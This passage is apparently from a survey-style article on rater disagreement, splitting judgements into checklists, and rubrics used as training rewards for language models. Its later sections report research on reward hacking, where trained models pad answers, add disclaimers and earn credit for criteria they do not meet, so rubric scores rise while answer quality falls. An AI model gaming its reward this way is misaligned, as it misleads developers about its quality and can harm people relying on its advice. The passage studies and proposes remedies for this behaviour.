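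A developer who needs one decision per item can still record how raters divide and choose a threshold later. Suppose 30% of raters consider a comment toxic. A children's site might remove anything that more than 20% find toxic, while a political forum might set the limit at 50%. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, "not toxic", the children's site can't apply its policy. Choosing the threshold is still a value judgement, but people can see it and change it without labelling everything again.

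Keeping each rater's labels separate can help even when the model outputs a single verdict. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Davani and colleagues on detecting abuse, in which models that learned from each rater's labels separately predicted the combined label better than models trained on the combined label alone.

The more serious objection is the cost of collecting enough labels. If 40% of people would call a comment toxic, the share among five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, too large to distinguish a contested comment from a fairly clear one. With 100 raters, the standard error falls to 5 points, but the labels cost 20 times as much. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people but covered only 15 texts. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (2024), a survey of methods that preserve disagreement, describes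 an earlier review that similarly concluded that learning from disagreement takes many careful judgements of each item.

A developer doesn't have to accept this drawback for the whole dataset. Raters could first give their own opinions on a small sample to show where people disagree, and the developer could then write a rule for the rest. Collecting a small number of response sets may also be practical. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, about 100 pairs of labels, each with a forced choice and a response set for the same item, were enough to choose judges almost as well as complete response sets did. For simple yes/no questions, the researchers think marking both answers may be easier for raters than picking one, though they say this needs more study.

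## Splitting one judgement into smaller ones

Developers can also break a large question into parts. For example, they might ask raters whether a summary mentions each of twenty facts, instead of asking whether the summary is good. Raters often agree more about the parts, as they did in *Safe RLHF* when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. But the combined answers may not match a good overall judgement.

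### Why small questions raise agreement

A rater who compares two long answers has to remember both, notice where they differ and decide how much each difference matters. With a narrower question, the rater has less to remember and knows what to look for. For example, two raters who check whether a summary gives the date of an election will look for the same few words.

Smaller questions also keep raters from each applying their own weights to different qualities. Suppose two raters agree that answer A deserves 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for friendliness, and that answer B deserves 6 and 9. The first rater gives accuracy 70% of the weight, so A wins by 7.8 to 6.9. The second gives it 30%, so B wins by 8.1 to 6.2. They disagree about which answer is better even though they agree on all four scores.

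If the developer collects only the four scores, these raters will agree completely. The developer then has to choose the weights, and A wins only if accuracy gets more than about 57% of the weight.

Adding up many small labels also gives a result with less random error than a single label, just as combining the labels of several raters does, as long as a rater's mistakes on different parts are mostly independent.

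### What a list of parts leaves out

Adding up the scores for the parts assumes that each part's value doesn't depend on the others. If a chatbot gives a traveller the right departure time but the wrong station, the answer scores half marks on a checklist with one item for each, even though the traveller would miss the train.

The order of a summary's sentences can mislead readers even when each sentence is accurate. Suppose a newspaper reports that three patients died of infections at a hospital, that the hospital then hired a new cleaning firm, and that its director later resigned. A summary reads: "The hospital hired a new cleaning firm. Three patients died of infections. The director resigned." A rater who checks these sentences one at a time will pass all three, but many readers will conclude that the new firm caused the deaths.

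*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes a way to produce such texts in bulk. The researchers have a language model split a true account into events in chronological order, then shuffle the events and write a fluent text in the new order. They measure distortion as the share of event pairs in the wrong order, which is one in three for the hospital summary.

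A developer could add an item on whether the order of events gives the right impression. That would catch the hospital summary, but raters would disagree about it almost as much as about "is this summary misleading?" Somebody also has to think of the item first. If no item covers tone, or whether the answer addresses the user's worry, the new items cover less than the original question did.

### Checking summaries fact by fact

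In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) asked human judges much the same question about summaries in parts and as a whole. For the version in parts, they split human-written reference summaries of news stories and chats into short facts. Crowdworkers who had passed a test then marked whether each fact appeared in a machine-written summary. The resulting dataset covers about 22,000 summaries.

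For 100 of the news articles, workers from the same pool also scored each summary from 1 to 5 in three different ways. The correlations below compare the average scores of 12 summarisation systems.

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha | Correlation with fact score | Correlation with summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary contain this fact? | 0.76 | – | −0.30 |
| How similar is it to the reference summary? | 0.27 | 0.76 | −0.55 |
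| How well does it cover the article? | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.88 |
| How good is it? (article not shown) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The first two questions concern overlap with the reference summary. Alpha was much higher when that judgement was split into facts, though the 0.76 comes from the larger dataset, and the systems ranked in a fairly similar order. So splitting in itself seems to have reduced validity only a little, if at all. The results changed when raters compared the summary with the article instead of the reference. GPT-3, then a leading language model, scored highest of four systems on coverage of the article and lowest on facts. Raters gave the reference summaries lower coverage scores than the summaries from any of the four systems.

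The coverage ratings probably reflect a general liking for certain summaries, especially long ones, so their disagreement with the fact scores doesn't show that the fact scores are wrong. Across the 12 systems, the coverage ratings correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who had not seen the article. In a small check on four raters, a person's own rating without the article predicted their coverage rating better (0.40) than other people's coverage ratings did (0.19).

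The near-zero correlation between facts and coverage also depends on how the researchers combined the facts into a score. They penalized summaries longer than the reference, and set the strength of the penalty so that scores would no longer rise with length. Without the penalty, the published averages for the 12 systems correlate with length at about 0.76. The scoring formula, which no rater saw, therefore probably accounts for part of the gap between facts and coverage.

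Every fact also counts equally, so leaving out who won an election lowers the score by as much as leaving out where the winner gave a speech. Liu and colleagues note that the older method they built on gave facts different weights, and they hoped to explore weighting later.

The alpha of 0.76 covers only the step in which crowdworkers looked for the facts. The researchers wrote all the facts themselves, and they acknowledge that other people might have divided the summaries differently. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises the method because, without a clear definition of a unit, annotators put different amounts of content into each one. Some of the disagreement about what matters in a summary had moved to the writing of the facts, which the alpha does not measure.

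### Overall scores from experts

The crowdworkers' overall ratings were poor, but experts might do better. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, studied this with English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from a 2020 competition. For each language pair they used ten sets of translations, including two or three by people.

Six professional translators per language pair marked up to five errors in each segment of text and gave each error a type and a severity. A minor error usually added 1 penalty point, a major one 5, and a completely garbled segment 25. Six other professionals gave each segment one overall score from 0 to 6, and crowdworkers did the same.

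Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowdworkers ranked one of the human translations from Chinese seventh out of ten. Linguists had produced another human translation by rewording an existing German one as heavily as they could. The crowdworkers ranked it fifth, while the competition's own evaluation had ranked it last. The researchers think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

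Expertise therefore seems to have improved the rankings more than splitting did. The comparison isn't perfect, because each segment had three scores from professionals but only one from a crowdworker, and some of the difference may be noise.

Marking errors did have advantages over a professional's overall score. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), agreement between the error markers was 0.584 for German and 0.412 for Chinese, significantly better than with overall scoring. Freitag and colleagues add that error marking separates similar systems more clearly, citing two Chinese–English systems that were 0.04 apart on the overall scale and 0.29 apart in error points. But error points cover a wider range. As a share of the distance between the best and worst translations, the gaps are 9% and 12%, so this advantage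 is small.

On individual segments, the professionals' scores from the two methods correlated at only about 0.5. The researchers took error marking as their standard, so we can't tell from this figure which method was right. They argue that error marking makes it harder to mark down a correct translation for being unusual, because raters have to point to a fault. The raters also read each segment in its full document and looked for errors themselves, so they could report problems the developer had not foreseen. A fixed list of yes/no questions doesn't allow this.

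The scoring rules left out the "critical" severity that many versions of the method place above "major", because the researchers expected raters to disagree about the difference. Leaving it out does little harm with news stories, but on medicine labels a mistranslated dose would count no more than any other major error.

The researchers set the weight of a major error at 5 on statistical grounds, because this gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. One major error therefore counts as more serious than four minor ones, whereas with a weight of 3 it would count as less serious. Readers might have a view on which is right.

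### The same questions on different screens

Splitting a task can change the answers even if the wording stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the US label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They gave everyone the same definitions and examples but randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
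|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Each tweet: offensive language, then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters applied each label least often when the two questions shared a screen. The share of hate speech labels was 6.7 percentage points lower than in the layout that produced the most, a difference of about 600 in 9,000 labels.

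The study doesn't establish why. People who see both options may tick one and move on, while those who see only the hate speech question have no other way to express disapproval of a nasty tweet. Tiredness may also matter, since each question got fewer yeses when it came second in the layouts where people went through all the tweets twice.

Majority labels from different layouts agreed only moderately on hate speech, with alphas from 0.48 to 0.60. Two groups using the same layout would also have disagreed somewhat, and the study didn't measure how much, so the shares in the table are better evidence that layout matters. Those shares don't show which layout is most accurate, because the researchers had no correct labels for comparison. If a developer splits "is this harmful?" into several screens and the share of outputs labelled harmful rises, part of the rise may come from the layout.

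### Splitting the text but keeping one verdict

A developer can split answers into smaller parts for raters and still ask for one overall judgement. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that uses a language model to break two chatbot answers into claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface draws links between similar claims and shows less relevant ones in paler grey. Raters can still read the full answers, and then they choose the more helpful one.

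In the main experiment, 160 people made five comparisons with the interface and five without it. They chose the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with it and 61.6% without it, and using it took 18 seconds longer on average. When the researchers left out people who were completely certain of their choices, the improvement was 6.4 percentage points.

"Correct" here means the answer already recorded as preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data, so the experiment measured agreement with earlier raters, who had often disagreed with Anthropic's own researchers. The result is still mildly reassuring about validity, because the interface moved people's choices closer to those of the earlier raters, who had compared whole answers. If it had led people to judge something other than helpfulness, they should have agreed with the earlier raters less.

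This reassurance is based on only ten comparisons. The researchers excluded short answers, pairs that differed by more than 30 words, and questions requiring specialist knowledge. They also say the interface is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole. The grey print also reintroduces weights, because a model decides which claims to show as unimportant.

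Shi and colleagues also simulated raters with a language model. Every version of splitting beat whole-answer comparison when the simulated rater was erratic, but the gains levelled off with steadier raters. The researchers attribute the levelling off to the simulation, which treated every comparison between claims as equally important. The results fit the general pattern that splitting reduces noise and so helps most when ratings are noisy.

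### Checklists in clinical exams

Medical educators have compared checklists with overall judgements for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), trainees carry out a task at each of a series of timed stations. An examiner either ticks off specific actions on a checklist or gives global ratings, which are broader judgements of quality. Doctors with more training should do better on average, which provides a rough check on validity that most AI evaluations lack.

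Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training at eight stations with models of operations. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then gave global ratings, while the other gave only global ratings. The reliability of scores across stations was 0.79 for checklists, 0.85 for global ratings alone and 0.89 for global ratings after a checklist. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%.

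A common explanation is that checklists reward the thorough approach that beginners take, and so can penalise the skill they are supposed to measure. For example, a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis after three questions may lose marks for not asking seven more that a beginner would have asked.

Other results are more favourable to checklists. Reznick, Regehr and colleagues (1997), in *Testing technical skill via an innovative "bench station" examination*, tested 48 residents and found that checklist scores varied with training. In *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, global ratings distinguished between levels of training but checklists did not. That study had only 20 residents, so it could easily have missed a real difference in checklist scores.

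Wood and Pugh (2019) tested the belief that checklists can't detect expertise, using 27 exam stations taken by residents in internal medicine. Checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations. At only one station did global ratings rise while checklist scores did not. Wood and Pugh trace the belief mainly to a study of two psychiatry stations.

A 2015 systematic review of 45 studies also found that checklists distinguished between trainees better than earlier work had suggested. Average reliability between examiners was nearly the same for both methods, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Across stations, it was 0.69 for checklists and 0.80 for global ratings. Splitting the judgement had therefore done little for agreement between examiners, and the resulting scores were worse predictors of how a trainee would do at another station.

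Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, likewise found that a single global rating per station was as reliable as a detailed checklist. The checklist did worse in Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues' *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014), in which eight examiners watched videos of 22 residents treating a simulated emergency patient. A single examiner's scores had a reliability of 0.50 for an overall rating, but 0.30 for whether the checklist actions were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely. The examiners came from different medical specialties and said they disagreed about which items were relevant. Most residents also passed most items, which left little real variation for examiners to agree about.

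Yes/no items may be part of the problem. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* used a checklist with five-point items to assess how well 45 physicians performed heart ultrasounds. The checklist and the global rating both distinguished between levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. The researchers suggest that the five-point scale helped. If so, some of the loss in other exams came from recording only whether an action happened, not how well it was done, and a developer could avoid that by scoring each item on a scale.

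### When splitting improves validity

The difference between these fields probably depends a lot on how good the overall judgements were to begin with. Crowdworkers who rated summaries seem to have relied on length, and those who rated translations undervalued good ones that were not literal. Smaller questions can improve judgements like these. Examiners who have performed an operation many times already agree fairly well about how a trainee did, and they can consider things that aren't on any checklist, so splitting their judgement can remove less noise and lose more useful information.

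Splitting also works better when judgements of the parts can be combined into a judgement of the whole. A long factual answer is roughly as accurate as its separate claims, unless their order or selection misleads. Relevance depends more on the answer as a whole. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o judged long answers to clinical questions. On a three-point scale, finer-grained instructions brought its labels closer to experts' labels for correctness but moved them further away for relevance.

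If the overall judgements were already good and the parts interact, splitting may raise agreement only because raters no longer decide the things they disagreed about. The developer decides these instead by choosing the items and weights. This is an improvement if the developer has good reasons for the weights. Higher agreement is not a good reason, because raters would agree just as much on the parts if the weights were wrong.

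Developers can ask raters to judge both the parts and the whole. The surgeons who filled in a checklist first gave global ratings as reliable and valid as those of the surgeons who did not. Raters of AI outputs could likewise check the individual facts and then say whether the output as a whole is misleading. If a rater passes all three sentences of the hospital summary but calls the summary misleading, the developer learns that the list needs an item about the order of events.

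## Rubrics as a training reward

Developers use rubrics as a training reward for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where a program can't check an answer as it can check a sum. An LLM judge scores each answer against the rubric's criteria, and training makes the model write answers that score higher. Usually no human rater judges whether an answer misleads as a whole.

### How a rubric becomes a score

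Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual formula. Each criterion has a weight w, and the judge's verdict c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With k criteria, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria counts no more than one with seven. The model writes several answers to each prompt (16 in this study), and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

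One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

The table shows how two invented answers score on the dataset's rubric, using the weights from the study's training runs. The first calculates the 780 units, tells the doctor to give them all, and warns about overcorrection. The second recommends 150 units and explains why, but shows no calculation.

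| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with calculation | Safe dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says the values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no |
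| Avoids leaving out the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The dangerous answer scores higher. The dose is one of two criteria marked "essential", but it is worth only 1.0 of the 5.3 points, and easier criteria make up for missing it. An answer that met every criterion would outscore both. The problem arises when the model can't yet produce that answer reliably but can earn the easier points.

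Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole list of criteria and asked for one score from 1 to 10. The judge can then decide that a wrong dose ruins the answer, whatever else the answer gets right. This version did best overall, but it loses some of the transparency that makes rubrics attractive, because nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria.

### How experts write and check the criteria

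The best-known expert-written rubrics are in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34, called consensus criteria, recur across many. OpenAI describes the subset of the benchmark that uses these 34 as validated by two or more physicians.

Physicians also recorded 60,896 verdicts on whether answers met specific consensus criteria, usually two per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even though physicians had agreed that the criteria belonged in the rubric. Since 77% of cases passed overall, two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so the chance-corrected agreement is a little under 0.4.

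Rewording the criteria would probably not help much. Differences between criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and hardly any physicians were unusually strict or lenient. The odds of disagreement were 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Supplying the missing context might therefore raise agreement without narrowing the question, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation.

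The choice of criteria can change which model looks better. In OpenAI's results, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored higher than GPT-4o on the full benchmark (42.5% vs. 32.0%) but lower on the consensus subset (82.6% vs. 88.7%).

Expert rubrics are expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of theirs, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The models were given reference answers as a substitute for expert advice. On HealthBench, training with these rubrics gave a score of 35.9%, about the same as training with rubrics written by physicians (34.8%). When the models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

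Human rubric writers can also take a prompt too literally. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". A literal rubric rewards lists of beginner's vocabulary, even if the rest of the conversation shows that the user is past that stage. To avoid this, the project's rubric writers read several model answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria.

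### Misapplied criteria and missing ones

A rubric score can be too high because the judge credits something the answer doesn't contain, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters (narrowing). A better judge can fix only the first problem.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it the point.

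To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but incomplete deletions would have to be very common to explain these figures.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both kinds of failure during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same criteria but did not affect the training.

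Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for things the panel did not accept. The reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar increase in medicine.

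The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of them, the judge gave full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer at most implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of what the criterion required. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, of the same kinds and in similar proportions.

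The strong judge matched human experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the criteria in that judge's runs. The weak judge matched the experts less well, so panel mistakes are a less likely explanation for the sharp rise in its runs.

### When the judge is good and the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the untrained model with the one trained under the strong judge in medicine. With the rubric, the panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without it, they preferred the *untrained* model's answer on 78.4%, and they also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

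| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers attribute this to rubrics mostly rewarding an answer for what it includes. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as listing three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong, padded or irrelevant.

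The trained model learned to do what the rubrics rewarded. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including content, up from 27.6%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

This is good evidence that a rubric score can rise while other measures of quality fall, but the size of the fall depends on how the researchers asked about quality. They told their rubric-free judges to treat conciseness as a separate dimension, to score correctness by the *number* of errors, and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. As training raised rubric scores, answers made more claims and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false did not rise with the score. A longer answer with the same error rate would therefore get a lower mark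 for correctness. That may be the right standard for a patient who could act on any of the errors, but a judge with different instructions might have been more forgiving.

The explanation is correlational, since nobody trained a second model on better-balanced rubrics. On HealthBench's questions, the same trained model lost 0.24 points in overall quality instead of 1.02. The researchers say the smaller effects fit HealthBench's rubrics, which give 76.1% of their weight to including things. But the judges who rated overall quality never saw those rubrics, and the model hadn't trained on them, so the smaller drop must have come from the questions or from chance.

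Every verdict in the main results came from a language model. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and the models they trained are far smaller than commercial ones. A larger model might more easily earn points by giving better answers, but it might also become better at earning points without improving its answers.

### Why optimisation makes narrowing worse

A rubric that tracks quality well when a developer tests it can still track quality badly on the answers that training produces. In ordinary answers, the qualities a rubric lists tend to occur together with those it omits. A model that mentions the right warning signs probably knows the subject, so the rest of its answer is probably accurate, and the rubric predicts that accuracy without checking it. Training weakens this link because a model can learn to mention warning signs without learning anything else.

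Suppose that each extra sentence in an answer has a 30% chance of meeting another criterion worth 0.05 of the reward, and a 10% chance of containing an error that no criterion covers. On average, twenty more sentences then add 0.3 to the reward and two errors to the answer. If the developer's test set contained only short answers, the lack of a penalty for these errors would have made little difference there. During training, however, each sentence the model adds raises its expected reward, even though longer answers contain more errors.

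When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all prompts, answers with higher rubric scores did not contain more false claims, because hard prompts led to both low scores and more errors. But when they followed each prompt through training, false claims increased as the rubric score rose (a correlation of 0.18). A developer who looked only at the pooled figures might have concluded that the rubric was a safe stand-in for accuracy.

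The convergent correlation in the earlier formula for validity therefore describes one set of outputs, and training replaces that set with another. Training also searches for whatever scores well, much as GopherCite could pass the support test with a false answer by finding a suitable quotation. A human examiner's checklist has the same gaps, but trainees are less likely to find them because few get thousands of attempts.

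Errors by the judge can also matter more in training than a test on fixed answers suggests. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a strong judge with a weak, much cheaper one. On a fixed set of answers from GPT-4 models, the weak judge scored 76.3 for its match with medical experts and the strong judge 80.2, on a version of the F1 score that runs to 100. But by the end of training, the share of new credit that the panel rejected was at least three times as high with the weak judge.

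Longer training on rubrics can make a model worse. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it regularly on a difficult part of HealthBench. Its score from a judge stronger than the training judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600. Both judges used the same test rubrics, so the gap between their scores reflects misapplied criteria rather than missing ones.

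### Groups of criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem more to the weighted sum than to the criteria. A weighted sum can give a reminder to drink water as many points as a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, and the reminder is far easier to add.

The researchers first edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and watched how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without saying anything useful about it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward.

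Their remedy puts the criteria in a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has three criteria that the model meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A small increase in the probability of meeting the hard criterion raises the chance of getting the group's credit by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times that increase. The same increase on an easy criterion raises it by only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times as much. Improving on the hard criterion therefore adds nine times as much to the expected reward, whereas in a weighted sum with equal weights the same improvement on any of the three adds the same amount.

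In the bicarbonate example, the developer could put the recommended dose, the reason for it and the warning about overcorrection in one group, and the other four criteria in a second. The safe answer would still score 0.49, and the dangerous one would fall to zero. But if the developer put the formula in the group with the dose, both answers would score zero and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

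The researchers tested the idea by training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. In the table, "coverage" is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training did not use.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
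| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave too much out is therefore incomplete, because the same criteria did less harm when the researchers combined them differently. Limiting length had almost no effect. *InclusionMed* (2026) says that HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' questions, reports a score adjusted for length. This adjustment may make comparisons fairer, but these results suggest that shorter answers alone wouldn't repair the reward.

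Grouping isn't clearly better than asking the judge for one overall score with the whole checklist in view. The researchers acknowledge that they can't claim a strict all-or-nothing rule is the best choice. In all the better versions, no criterion earns points by itself. In science, grouping the original criteria helped much less, and most of the improvement came from also rewriting them.

All the rubric-trained models in the table also remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attribute the untrained model's high score to cautious answers that meet few of the specific requirements. However, a model trained only to imitate the example answers supplied with the rubrics reached 66.3, higher than any of the rubric-trained models. A larger model trained this way on science examples, though, lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science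 questions.

### Dropped and revised criteria

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all answers to a given prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable, but the selection changes from step to step. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore gets no reward on the steps that leave that criterion out.

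Dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, as graded by the stronger judge. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with all the criteria kept. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

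These gains are smaller than they look. The ordinary run's peak scores, 31.2% and 67.5%, were higher than the late averages with dropping, so a developer who stopped training then would have done at least as well. Dropping criteria mainly helps developers who don't know when to stop, and it can't supply a criterion missing from the full list.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find the stopping point without a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows while the model is learning what the criteria require. In each of their four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The method detects when training stops improving the rubric score, but it doesn't detect problems with the rubric itself.

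Revising the rubric can address its omissions. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compare answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model, and turn the differences into new criteria during training. They report results up to 8% better than with fixed rubrics.

Fan and Yoon revise rubrics for a more limited purpose, which is to clarify vague wording while keeping the original requirements. For instance, they change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Their method also caps the credit for each criterion according to how fully the answer contains and supports the required content, and lowers the reward for padded or irrelevant answers. The method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary rubric training.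 Because it combines several changes, it's hard to know how much the revisions contributed.

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a bad answer that gets full marks, and another revise the rubric until that answer loses points. In the paper's example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France also passes an answer that puts Paris in Asia. Scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method, and training on them gave the best results in 13 of 15 tests. But the gap remains if none of the models recognises the fault in the bad answer.

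### Penalties for errors

Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included "pitfall" criteria, which penalize common mistakes and so could correct rubrics that reward too much and punish too little. Removing these criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suspect that the models writing the rubrics were poor at predicting which mistakes would matter.

Another weakness of a penalty inside a weighted sum is that the model can earn the points back elsewhere. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, instead uses a veto, so one confirmed pitfall cancels the credit from the positive criteria. The failure clauses in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* do this within each group. For example, an answer might fail the group if it delays urgent care. With the clauses, recommending a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points instead of leaving it unchanged. Removing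 them lowered appropriateness after training by 2.3 points, a modest effect.

Specific penalties cover only the mistakes someone foresaw. A general one, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", covers the rest, but the grader again has to judge whether everything in the answer is true, which is hard. That difficulty may be worth accepting for such an important criterion.

### Where rubrics beat the alternatives

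The alternative to a rubric is often a judge that scores each answer from 1 to 10 without a list of criteria, and such a judge can also reward length and confident style. In Gunjal and colleagues' test on HealthBench, a model trained on these scores got 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and their best rubric version reached 35.9%. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so it may miss the same things as the training rubrics. But rubric training also gave scores up to 7% higher (in relative terms) than the 1-to-10 judge on GPQA-Diamond, where a model can't raise its score by mentioning more things.

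Rubrics also help judges choose between existing answers. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), rubrics raised two open-weight judges' accuracy on a standard set of comparisons by more than six percentage points. Such results support using rubrics for evaluation, but nobody had optimised the answers against the rubric.

Results differ by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared untrained models with models trained on the ordinary weighted sum, without seeing a rubric. The figures are the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the *untrained* model.

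| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
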